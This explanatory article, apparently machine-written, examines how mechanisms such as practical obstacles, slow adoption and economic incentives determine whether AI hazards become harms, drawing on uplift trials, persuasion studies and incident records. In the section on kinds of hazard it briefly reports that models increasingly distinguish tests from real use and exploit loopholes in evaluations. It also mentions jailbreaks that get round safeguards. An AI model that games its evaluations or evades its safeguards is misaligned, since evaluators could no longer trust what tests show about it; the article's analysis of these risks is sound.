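# How countervailing mechanisms determine whether AI hazards become harms in deployment

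## How a hazard becomes a harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can write working software, explain laboratory procedures and carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The same abilities could help a criminal break into a company's network, or let a faulty system do damage before anyone notices. Whether they do also depends on factors outside the system. A would-be attacker may lack money or patience, a company may hold back a product that could ruin its reputation, an engineer may catch the error in time, and the victim may have good backups. These are examples of what researchers in AI safety and AI governance call *countervailing mechanisms*, processes that make a hazard less likely to cause harm or reduce the harm it causes. An *amplifying mechanism*, such as commercial pressure to skip tests, does the opposite.

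### Terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from safety engineering. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) lists "hazard", "risk" and "threat" among the terms that writers on AI often use interchangeably, although each has a distinct meaning in its original field. A *hazard* is a capability, tendency or use of an AI system that could cause harm. *Harm* is damage that has occurred, and a "realised" hazard is one that has caused harm. For example, a language model that can write convincing fraudulent emails is a hazard from the day its developer finishes training it, and the harm starts when somebody loses money to the fraud.

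Definitions of a hazard differ. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by over 100 experts, defines a hazard as an event or activity with the potential to cause harm, which seems to leave out a capability that nobody has yet used. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) includes capabilities and tendencies. The wider definition is more useful here because many countervailing mechanisms operate after a system has a capability but before anyone uses it.

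*Exposure* is the extent to which a hazard can reach people, organisations or systems, and *vulnerability* is how badly it would hurt those it reached. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, illustrate the distinction with a chemical plant. Its owner can switch to less dangerous chemicals (a smaller hazard), build far from any town (less exposure) or give the workers protective clothing (less vulnerability). They express risk as Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability, and divide by the "ability to cope" where recovery matters, but they use the multiplication sign only to show that the factors interact. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) has a similar scheme, with "response" as its fourth element. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies to AI the standard engineering definition of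 *risk*, which combines the probability of harm with its severity.

*Deployment* means any use of a system in which its actions can affect the world. This includes internal use by the developer and tests in which the system can reach real networks, so a model can cause harm before it has any customers.

### Four kinds of hazard

*Misuse* is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, cites, among other cases, a report by Microsoft and OpenAI that state-sponsored hackers from North Korea, Iran, Russia and China had used ChatGPT for phishing. Phishing messages trick people into revealing passwords or other sensitive data.

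An *accident* happens without anyone intending harm. Arkansas used an algorithm to set the hours of home care that people with disabilities received. The algorithm mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and Hoffmann recounts that it got the calculation wrong for more than 19% of people in the programme.

In *misaligned behaviour*, a system uses its capabilities, perhaps very well, in ways that conflict with what people intended. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, which could hide a dangerous capability from evaluators. They classify loss of control as a "malfunction", together with ordinary errors. But it is useful to separate the two because more testing tends to expose ordinary errors, whereas a system that behaves differently under test may pass.

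*Systemic effects* arise when AI spreads through a society and changes how people and institutions behave, even if every system works as designed and no user intends harm. In early evidence, Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing.

### The steps from capability to harm

Several things must happen before a capability harms anyone. Two cases to compare are an imagined ransomware attack, in which a criminal locks a hospital's files and demands payment, and the Arkansas algorithm.

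| Step | Ransomware attack | Arkansas algorithm | What can act here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The criminal gets hold of a capable model | The state adopts the software | Limits on release; economic incentives to sell or withhold |
| Attempt or failure | The criminal picks a target and begins | The software miscounts a patient's needs | Fear of arrest; testing before use |
| Success | The attack would work if nobody resisted | The error turns into an allocation of hours | Practical obstacles, such as missing skills or equipment |
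| Failure of defences | Security staff miss the intrusion | Officials accept the figure | Human and automated oversight; better security |
| Damage | The hospital cancels operations | Patients lose care | Backups and spare capacity |
| Recovery | Engineers restore the files | A lawsuit exposes the error | Repair, redress, correction |

Correction after an incident appears in the last row, but much of its value comes from changing the obstacles that the next attacker or faulty system faces at earlier steps. Societal adaptation means changes outside the AI system that reduce the harm from a capability already available. It can act at several steps, depending on whether it avoids a harmful use, defends against it or remedies its effects. Amplifying mechanisms act at the same steps. For example, a published method for getting round a model's safeguards widens access, and a hospital that cuts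 its security budget makes the fourth step easier.

Hendrycks and Mazeika warn against taking a sequence like this too literally. Complex systems have feedback loops and several causes at once, so a search for a single "root cause" tends to miss conditions such as a poor safety culture or pressure to work fast. An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute makes the same objection to AI regulation that concentrates on models, and compares it to the response to Hurricane Katrina. Attention to the broken levee led to a $14.5 billion flood-control system, but weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths. The essay concludes that reducing the hazard in one component after another may not add up to less harm. This is a good argument for looking at every row of the table, but it gives little reason to neglect the first. If the model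 never reaches the criminal, that route to harm is closed, however weak the hospital is.

### A simple model of expected harm

With some loss of detail, the steps for a deliberate attack reduce to a product:

*Expected yearly harm = attempts × chance of success × chance that defences fail × loss per success*

"Chance of success" is the share of attempts that would work if there were no defences, and the third term is the share of those that get past the defences. "Expected" means the average over many years. The following figures are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

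| Situation | Calculation | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 × 1% × 50% × $10 million | $5 million |
| AI triples the chance of success | 100 × 3% × 50% × $10 million | $15 million |
| Defences then fail only 10% of the time | 100 × 3% × 10% × $10 million | $3 million |
| Attempts also double | 200 × 3% × 10% × $10 million | $6 million |

Harm is lower in the third row than at the start, even though the attackers' chance of success has tripled. In the fourth row, harm is slightly higher than at the start. Knowing only that AI tripled the chance of success is therefore not enough to predict whether harm will rise or fall.

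Murray and colleagues built a real version of this model for nine types of cyberattack. They estimate expected annual damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. The probability of success is itself a product, because an attack has several stages (getting in, gaining higher privileges, moving through the network) and fails if any necessary stage fails. An attack with ten stages, each 80% likely to succeed given that the previous one did, works about 11% of the time. If AI raises every stage to 90%, the attack works about 35% of the time, so modest help at each stage can triple the expected damage. But if the attacker always fails at one necessary stage and AI doesn't help with it, the expected damage stays at zero.

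Murray and colleagues mainly study *uplift*, the increase in a person's chance of completing a task that comes from using AI rather than existing tools. They also apply the term to increases in the number of attacks and the size of the targets. With the AI systems of October 2025, estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase across them. Estimated risk fell in the other two. The estimators predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the averages, so part of the fall may be an artefact of the method. The estimators for eight of the nine scenarios were language models playing the part of security experts, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

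Two of their simplifications concern countervailing mechanisms. They assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, because even leading models remain open to jailbreaking (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). They also leave out new defences that people might develop in response, because they expect attackers to adopt AI sooner than defenders. Both choices raise the estimates, but they are defensible for the short run. The results are best read as what would happen if nobody reacted.

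### Why the terms do not stay still

The terms of the product affect one another because people react when one of them changes. A higher chance of success may attract more attackers, as Murray and colleagues note, in which case tripling that chance while holding attempts at 100 gives too low a figure. The figure may instead be too high if fear of attacks leads hospitals to buy better security.

Multiplying averages can give the wrong answer even without any reaction. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) criticised a similar formula, then used in protecting American infrastructure against terrorists, for ignoring correlations among its terms. With the invented starting figures, 100 attempts at 1% make one workable attack a year. Suppose that attack is equally likely to strike a firm whose defences fail 10% of the time and that stands to lose $18 million,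 or a firm whose defences fail 90% of the time and that stands to lose $2 million. The averages are still 50% and $10 million, so the formula still gives $5 million. The true expected harm is $1.8 million, because the firm with the better defences has more to lose. If the two losses are swapped, the expected harm is $8.2 million.

Protection is also harder to allocate when attackers think ahead. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine an attacker choosing between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with 60%. The defender can protect one target heavily, cutting the deaths from a successful attack there from 1 million to 100,000, or protect both lightly, cutting them to 200,000 at either. If the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, he will turn to A in the 40% of cases where it would not. Splitting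 the protection then saves 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for protecting B alone. A defender who looked only at the two chances of success would expect the attacker to choose B and would protect only B.

Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can research both plans. They call this the case of lowest risk to the defender because it is the only one in which the attacker sometimes doesn't attack. They seem to be wrong on their own figures. The chance of an attack falls from 100% to 72%, but every attack now succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%. Someone who counted only attempts would think the danger had fallen. AI that helped criminals scout their targets could likewise reduce the number of attempts while increasing the number that succeed.

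### What recorded incidents show

Hoffmann started from harms and worked back to their causes. She used the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection that opened in November 2020 and held more than 1,200 incidents of harm or near misses by October 2025. She first looked for recurring patterns in CSET's close study of over 200 incidents, in which analysts traced the "chain of harm", the series of events between a system's deployment and the damage. Because those incidents were not chosen at random, she then checked the patterns against a random sample of 200.

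The result was six mechanisms of harm. Three involve intent: systems built to do harm, such as apps that make fake nude images of real people; misuse of systems built for something else; and attacks on AI systems themselves. The other three, which don't involve intent, are AI failure, failure of human oversight, and "integration harm". AI failure covers errors, malfunctions and bias. Human oversight failed in an English test for immigrants to Britain, where voice-recognition software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious over three years. The human reviewers might have questioned such a high figure, but they still declared more than half of those tests invalid. In integration harm, the system works as intended but in the wrong setting. After Chicago's police adopted a gunfire detector, its alerts sent officers out about 70 times a day, and they became slower to reach people who had called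 911.

AI failure was by far the most common mechanism in the random sample, playing a part in 89 of the 200 incidents. Most incidents involved no intent to harm. The split between purpose-built systems and misuse is less certain, because in 48 incidents Hoffmann could not tell which of the two was involved.

She also concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated "only weakly" with the capabilities of models. She supports this with examples of simple, single-purpose systems that did serious damage. She reports no correlation coefficient, and a proper estimate would need to know how many systems of each kind were in use without incident, which the database does not record. Simple algorithms have been setting benefits, bail and work schedules for years, so more people have been exposed to them, even though their capabilities were small. The examples do show that a system need not be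 powerful to be harmful, which is a problem for rules that sort AI systems by the computing power used to train them. A more capable system put in the same place might still do more damage.

The record is an even weaker guide to rare, severe harms. It depends on journalists, who favour striking and topical stories, and it captures little of the damage that builds up without a distinct event. More important, it is short. A catastrophe with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 94% chance of not appearing in six years of records. Yet such events can dominate the average. A 1-in-200 yearly chance of a $1 billion loss has an expected cost of $5 million, the same as the starting point in the table. Murray and colleagues suspect that damage per attack follows this pattern, with rare disasters making up much of the total, and they concede that experts find the extremes hard to estimate.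 Past frequencies are also little help in estimating the risk of an attack that nobody could carry out before AI, because the baseline is zero and multiplying it still gives zero.

The last step, recovery, may differ too. A hospital can restore its files and a court can order an agency to recalculate. But Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that if people lost control of a powerful AI system, they might be unable to cope, and no number of recoverable incidents would reveal that in advance. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on harms of this sort as modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. Such methods can produce very different results. Murray and colleagues consulted both nine human experts and simulated experts for only one scenario, ransomware against smaller firms, and the two groups' estimates of how much AI would add to the risk differed in places by more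 than a factor of ten.

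## Practical obstacles between capability and use

An AI system that scores well on a virology exam may still not enable anyone to make a virus. Someone has to obtain materials and equipment, do the work by hand, pay for it, and want the result enough to continue after several failures. Similarly, a propagandist needs an audience, and a hospital that buys diagnostic software has to change how its doctors work. The requirement that holds a project back the most is its *limiting step*.

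Help with any step other than the hardest one changes little. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of finding correct instructions and a 5% chance of carrying them out, so his overall chance is 4.5%. Guaranteeing correct instructions would raise this only to 5%, while doubling his chance of carrying them out would raise it to 9%. Similarly, if a project needs a week of reading and a year of practical work, an AI system that does all the reading saves about 2% of the time.

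Tests of AI tend to cover tasks that are easy to mark, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam rewards the recall of legal knowledge, which language models are good at. Preparing a legal filing is much harder to test because it takes judgement, and reasonable lawyers disagree about what a good filing looks like.

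The person using a system can also limit what it achieves. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, and novices with help from language models scored 28%. The latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. The novices may have had older models, but they probably also lost points by asking poor questions or doubting correct replies.

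### The Active Site trial

The best evidence on physical work comes from a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests, so refusals should not explain a poor result.

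Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no protocol. They had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with language models completed all three (5.2%), against five with the internet alone (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The models seemed to help more with individual steps. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided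 four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

So few people finished that the main comparison was not very informative. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if the models had doubled the odds of success.

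Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model that pooled all five tasks. It estimates that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74, a moderate hindrance, to 2.62, more than a doubling. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies in that range. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. These results deserve less weight than a planned analysis would, because the researchers chose the model after seeing how low the completion rates were and because it relies partly on information from the easier tasks. Still, the upper end of the interval makes a tenfold uplift for novices with the AI models tested very unlikely.

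The figures aren't a direct estimate of the chance that a novice could make a weapon. Making one would be harder than completing the trial's tasks, because a real attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials that the trial supplied. Hong and colleagues also simplified some of the tasks and didn't ask anyone to combine them into one continuous project. But the trial may have understated how useful AI could be, since participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

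A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, adds that the trial tested only one scenario, in which a novice wants to do something he could not do before. A team of experts designing something new might gain much more or much less, but such a team is harder to recruit and its success is harder to define. The co-author also suggests running similar trials about twice a year, because four leading models were released during this one. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

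### Unskilled hands or bad advice?

A natural explanation for the failures is a lack of *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people acquire by doing a job and can't easily put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a technique is easier to copy after watching someone use it. If a lack of tacit knowledge was the main obstacle, better text from better models would add little.

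Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND, a research institute, re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat logs. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans describe a task in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA at a computer and then join them in the lab. In the group with language models, 60 people asked for materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. Only 12 finished the task, so 44 people seemed to have the right plan but lack the skill to carry it out.

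But many of the 56 asked for several pieces, right and wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people used both a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, a rate of 41%, which is about twice what the original count implied. The models often gave bad advice, quickly producing answers that "looked plausible but were wrong," as one of the trial's authors told Hindustan Times.

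If all 60 had chosen correctly and then done as well at the bench as those 29, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who choose well may also be better at bench work. Still, how much of the obstacle was bad advice matters, because better models can remove that part. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift.

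Jia, Bostock and Mak, another group at SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so security policy should not rely on inexperience. The trial gives them some support. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard for people without a mentor, yet more than half of those with only the internet managed it. But about 93% of the same group failed to complete the core tasks, even though they had equipment and materials that no attacker could count on. Inexperience was a considerable obstacle in 2025, but the evidence that it will remain one is much weaker.

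*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone. The tasks are too unlike those of the trial for a direct comparison with 1.42, but the larger figure is what one would expect if AI helped most with the steps that involve information.

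More recent tests suggest that models also have trouble with practical judgement. For *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time and asked what experiment to do next. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint showed that they had the relevant knowledge. The test has only 20 cases, and its criteria depend on what the laboratory decided, which may not have been the only sensible choice. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* raises a related problem with older tests, which use charts and images that scientists selected for publication, whereas everyday laboratory work produces failed experiments and conflicting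 observations.

A person who lacks manual skill can also pay to have the work done. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* describes a Ginkgo Bioworks service in which a scientist submits a protocol in plain language and gets a price for having machines run it. Services like this could make manual skill less of an obstacle, but they also give a company the chance to refuse the order, as DNA suppliers can when they screen customers' requests.

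### Fake media and the need for an audience

*Synthetic media*, meaning images, sound or video generated by AI, is now easy to produce. People have long worried that deepfakes, which are convincing fakes of real people, would swing elections. A common reply is that political liars are limited by the size of their audience (*reach*) and by how many people want to believe them (*demand*), rather than by the supply of fakes, and that a better fake increases neither reach nor demand. Liars could already use a crude edit or a real photograph with a false caption.

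*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and other institutions, allows a partial test of this. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a human or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could prepare beforehand and competed for cash bonuses. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a non-political chat, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

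The AI systems' advantage over human debaters seems to come from volume. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Accuracy mattered less, and people suspected persuaders of making things up almost as often when the claims were true as when they were false.

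These results count against the part of the argument about demand, because people didn't only accept what they already wanted to hear. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. However, an opinion on a policy may be easier to shift than loyalty to a party. The experiments also used written argument, so they don't show how voters would respond to a forged video of a candidate.

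The argument about reach is stronger. The participants had agreed to take part in paid research, and the typical conversation on policy lasted 14 minutes. Few voters would give a stranger's chatbot that much time. The effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

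Suppose a campaign gets one voter in a hundred to complete such a conversation. Average opinion would then move by about 0.13 points at first and 0.02 points several months later. Using AI instead of human persuaders would make the initial shift about 1.8 times larger, but reaching ten times as many voters would make it ten times larger. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise note that the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than how much it persuades each of them.

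AI can also increase reach, because a campaign no longer has to pay someone to hold each conversation. Reach is hardly an obstacle for some organisations. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and the developers decide which positions those chatbots will argue for. The limited reach of an outsider's deepfake therefore gives little reassurance about persuasion by a popular chatbot.

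A fraudster who uses a cloned voice to pose as a woman's grandson has to convince only her, and only until she sends the money. The last of the four experiments is the closest to this situation. Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence. More than four months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to give, but the charity already had the first donation. Fading would not matter to a thief who already had the money either. However, giving a few pence to a well-known charity is very different from sending one's savings to a caller, so the experiment cannot show how often such fraud works.

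Sexual images made without the consent of the person they depict require even less to cause harm. They can humiliate that person even if everyone who sees them knows they are fake, and even if they only circulate within one school class. Before image generators, anyone who wanted a convincing fake had to know how to edit photographs or pay someone who did. That was probably the main obstacle, and image-generation apps remove it.

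| | Election deepfake | Voice-clone fraud | Sexual image without consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience needed | Many voters | One victim | A few acquaintances, or none |
| Must people believe it? | Usually | Yes, briefly | No |
| How long must the effect last? | Until the vote | Until the payment | The harm can begin at once |
| Main obstacle left | Attention and reach | Contacting the victim and collecting the money | Willingness to do it; access to a tool and a photograph |

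This comparison concerns how easily a hazard becomes a harm and doesn't measure the harm's size. Even total losses to telephone fraud would not show how much AI had added, because criminals impersonated relatives and bank staff before they could clone voices.

### Slow adoption by organisations

Organisations face different obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, developing products from it, and getting people to adopt them. They argue that each stage has its own limits on how fast it can proceed and that the economic effects of AI will take decades. Adoption should be slowest where mistakes can do serious harm, such as in medicine. Slow adoption acts as a countervailing mechanism by limiting exposure, since a faulty program can harm fewer patients when fewer hospitals use it.

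Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence comes from about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or the mistreatment of children. Most of these systems still rely on statistical techniques that are decades old. They attribute much of the delay in adopting newer methods to safety, because complex models fail in ways that are hard to foresee. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor had already spotted the problem.

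Self-driving cars needed more than two decades of gradually expanding trials, because developers could not let them learn from unlimited crashes. Even without such dangers, organisations take time to rearrange their work. Factories saw little benefit from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines.

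This account persuasively explains why good products spread slowly, but it is a less reliable guide to harm. Organisations sometimes automated important decisions quickly, even though they were slow to adopt the newest methods. The simple systems in Narayanan and Kapoor's list make decisions about people's freedom and families, and simple algorithms like the one in Arkansas have already done serious damage.

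The essay's adoption figures are also becoming dated. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Newer evidence from the life sciences partly fits the essay's argument. According to R&D World, the Pistoia Alliance, an industry group, asked 300 industry leaders in spring 2026 where AI was delivering value. Of these, 54% named regulatory submissions and reporting, 21% research analysis, 13% the automation of workflows and experiments, and only 1% the "wet lab", where people handle physical samples.

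Many of the companies may use some AI at the bench, even though only 1% named it as the main benefit. The four answers add up to 89%, which suggests that each person chose one area. A mistake in a regulatory submission could delay a medicine or hide a risk, and the alliance's chief portfolio officer told R&D World that a person always reviews AI drafts before they go to a regulator. That check may explain why companies have adopted AI for important paperwork sooner than one would expect from the slow-adoption argument.

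Some employees use AI tools without waiting for their employer to adopt them. In a November 2025 survey of 150 laboratory scientists by Sapio Sciences, a software company that sells a competing product, 45% said they used public AI tools through personal accounts. An organisation can therefore be exposed to errors from a system it never decided to adopt and never put through the reviews that normally come with a formal purchase.

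Criminals have still less reason to wait. Someone running a telephone scam needs no regulator's approval, has no reputation to protect and can profit from a tool that usually fails, because each failed call costs him little. Unreliability is a greater obstacle when each attempt is expensive or likely to lead to arrest, as a biological attack would be. The slow-adoption argument is therefore strongest for accidents inside cautious organisations and weakest for cheap crimes that an attacker can repeat.

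The delay can also help attackers, because many of their targets are the same cautious organisations. A hospital that takes two years to approve new software may avoid a faulty diagnostic tool, but it may also wait two years for better protection against ransomware.

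## Economic incentives for and against safety

A firm that bears the cost of its AI's failures has a reason to prevent them. A hospital, for example, may take two years to approve diagnostic software partly because it would pay for the software's mistakes in lawsuits and lost patients. The company that wrote the software may pay much less, and so may have less reason to prevent those mistakes.

A firm gains from safety when its failures are visible to customers, traceable to the firm, and costly to it. Airlines meet all three conditions. A crash makes the news, the public learns whose aircraft it was, and passengers book elsewhere. A developer whose model helps a criminal write fraudulent emails may meet none, because the victim sees only an email, nobody knows which model wrote it, and the victim or her bank loses the money. Economists call such a loss an *externality*, a cost that an activity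 imposes on people other than those who chose to engage in it.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that competition has often made industries more dangerous, including American garment factories, meatpacking plants, steamboats and mines. In each case, companies could leave others to suffer the consequences of poor safety, and customers or workers had trouble judging how safe a company was. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies stopped competing at the expense of safety once regulation made them bear those consequences, and they expect regulation to work for AI too, one industry at a time.

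### Robotaxis and social media

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of incentives working well is the self-driving car. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, expanded cautiously and had the best safety record. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise expanded more aggressively and had a worse one, and Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture. Cruise lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025, while Uber had to sell its unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety partly explains why Waymo fared better.

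Waymo has since extended its lead. It sold about 50,000 rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 a week in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Uber now offers other companies' robotaxis through its app. Tesla, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as another aggressive company, has launched its Cybercab robotaxi in Austin, Texas, and federal regulators opened an investigation one day later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

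Four companies are too few to prove that safety pays. Waymo may have had better technology, which would explain both its safety record and its growth. Its owner, Alphabet, could also afford to wait longer for a profit than most owners could. When General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, it cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. Still, poor safety can clearly lead to commercial failure in at least one way, because a company without a licence can't sell rides. The cases are better evidence that a serious failure can ruin a firm than that the safest firm usually outcompetes its rivals.

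A firm can lose business because of a hazard that has not yet caused harm. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from every freeway in the state after three of its cars entered a closed construction zone and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. But the incentive to avoid such losses had not been enough to fix the fault, since a firm that wants to be safe may not know how. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes similar incidents earlier that year, in April and May, after which Waymo suspended freeway rides and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles.

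Commercial success also increases exposure to a product's hazards. The Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, but accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more of them on the road. A firm's safety record per mile is therefore a poor guide to the total harm its products do. The increase in accidents does not necessarily mean that the city's streets became more dangerous, since some Waymo rides replaced human driving.

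Narayanan and Kapoor contrast social media with cars. The algorithms that choose what users see are a kind of AI, and TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely on them more. The cause of a car crash is usually fairly clear, but researchers disagree about whether Instagram has anything to do with depression in teenagers who spend hours a day on it, so the damage to the company's reputation is slower and weaker. Regulators also had less to build on than in transport, where they have had more than a century to develop standards. Even carmakers were not expected to make their cars safe in the early decades.

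Firms can eventually have to pay large sums even when the science is contested, as recent cases against social media companies show. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found YouTube and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, according to Geo News' *Meta settles with teen during trial* (2026). In August Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years to settle claims by 48 states, and to introduce protections such as a two-hour daily limit for teenagers.

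Meta's $18 billion settlement with US states may not be large enough to deter harm. Spread evenly over ten years, it comes to less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue per year, or about 3% of its profit. Florida's attorney general refused to join because he considered the payments "peanuts". Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states* notes that Meta's shares closed about 1% higher on the day. This is weak evidence for his view, because investors may have expected something worse and a settlement removes uncertainty.

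New Mexico also stayed out of the settlement, and in October 2026 a judge ordered Meta to pay the state $25 billion, about an eighth of Meta's annual revenue, for deceiving users about privacy. According to WSVN's *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, the state's lawyers had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion because they thought the company would change only if its share price fell. Instead, the shares rose 2%. Meta will appeal and may get the amount reduced.

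The case grew out of the use of Facebook data in the 2016 election, ten years before the judgment. A manager who discounts future money at 10% a year would value each dollar of that penalty, ten years away, at 39 cents. She may also expect to have left the company by then.

### How much safety a firm will buy

A simple model shows how much it matters that others bear part of the loss. Suppose that a firm which spends nothing on safety has a probability p₀ of causing a disaster that costs D. Spending an amount s lowers the probability to p₀·e^(−s/k), where e is about 2.718 and k measures how expensive safety is. If k is $10 million, each additional $6.9 million halves the probability. The firm bears a share λ (the Greek letter lambda) of the loss, so it chooses s to make this total as small as possible:

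*Cost to the firm = s + λ·p₀·e^(−s/k)·D*

It should keep spending as long as another dollar saves it more than a dollar of expected loss. At a spending level of s, another dollar saves it λ·p₀·e^(−s/k)·D/k. Setting this equal to 1 and rearranging gives:

*p₀·e^(−s/k)·D = k/λ*

The left side is the expected harm that remains at the firm's chosen level of safety spending. A firm that bears a tenth of the loss therefore leaves ten times as much expected harm as one that bears all of it. Solving for s gives safety spending of k·ln(λ·p₀·D/k), or zero if λ·p₀·D is smaller than k. The figures below are invented and assume that k is $10 million and that p₀·D, the expected harm without any safety spending, is $1 billion.

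| Share of the loss the firm bears (λ) | Safety spending | Expected harm left | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $53 million | $5 million | $58 million |
| 1 | $46 million | $10 million | $56 million |
| 0.1 | $23 million | $100 million | $123 million |
| 0.01 | $0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |

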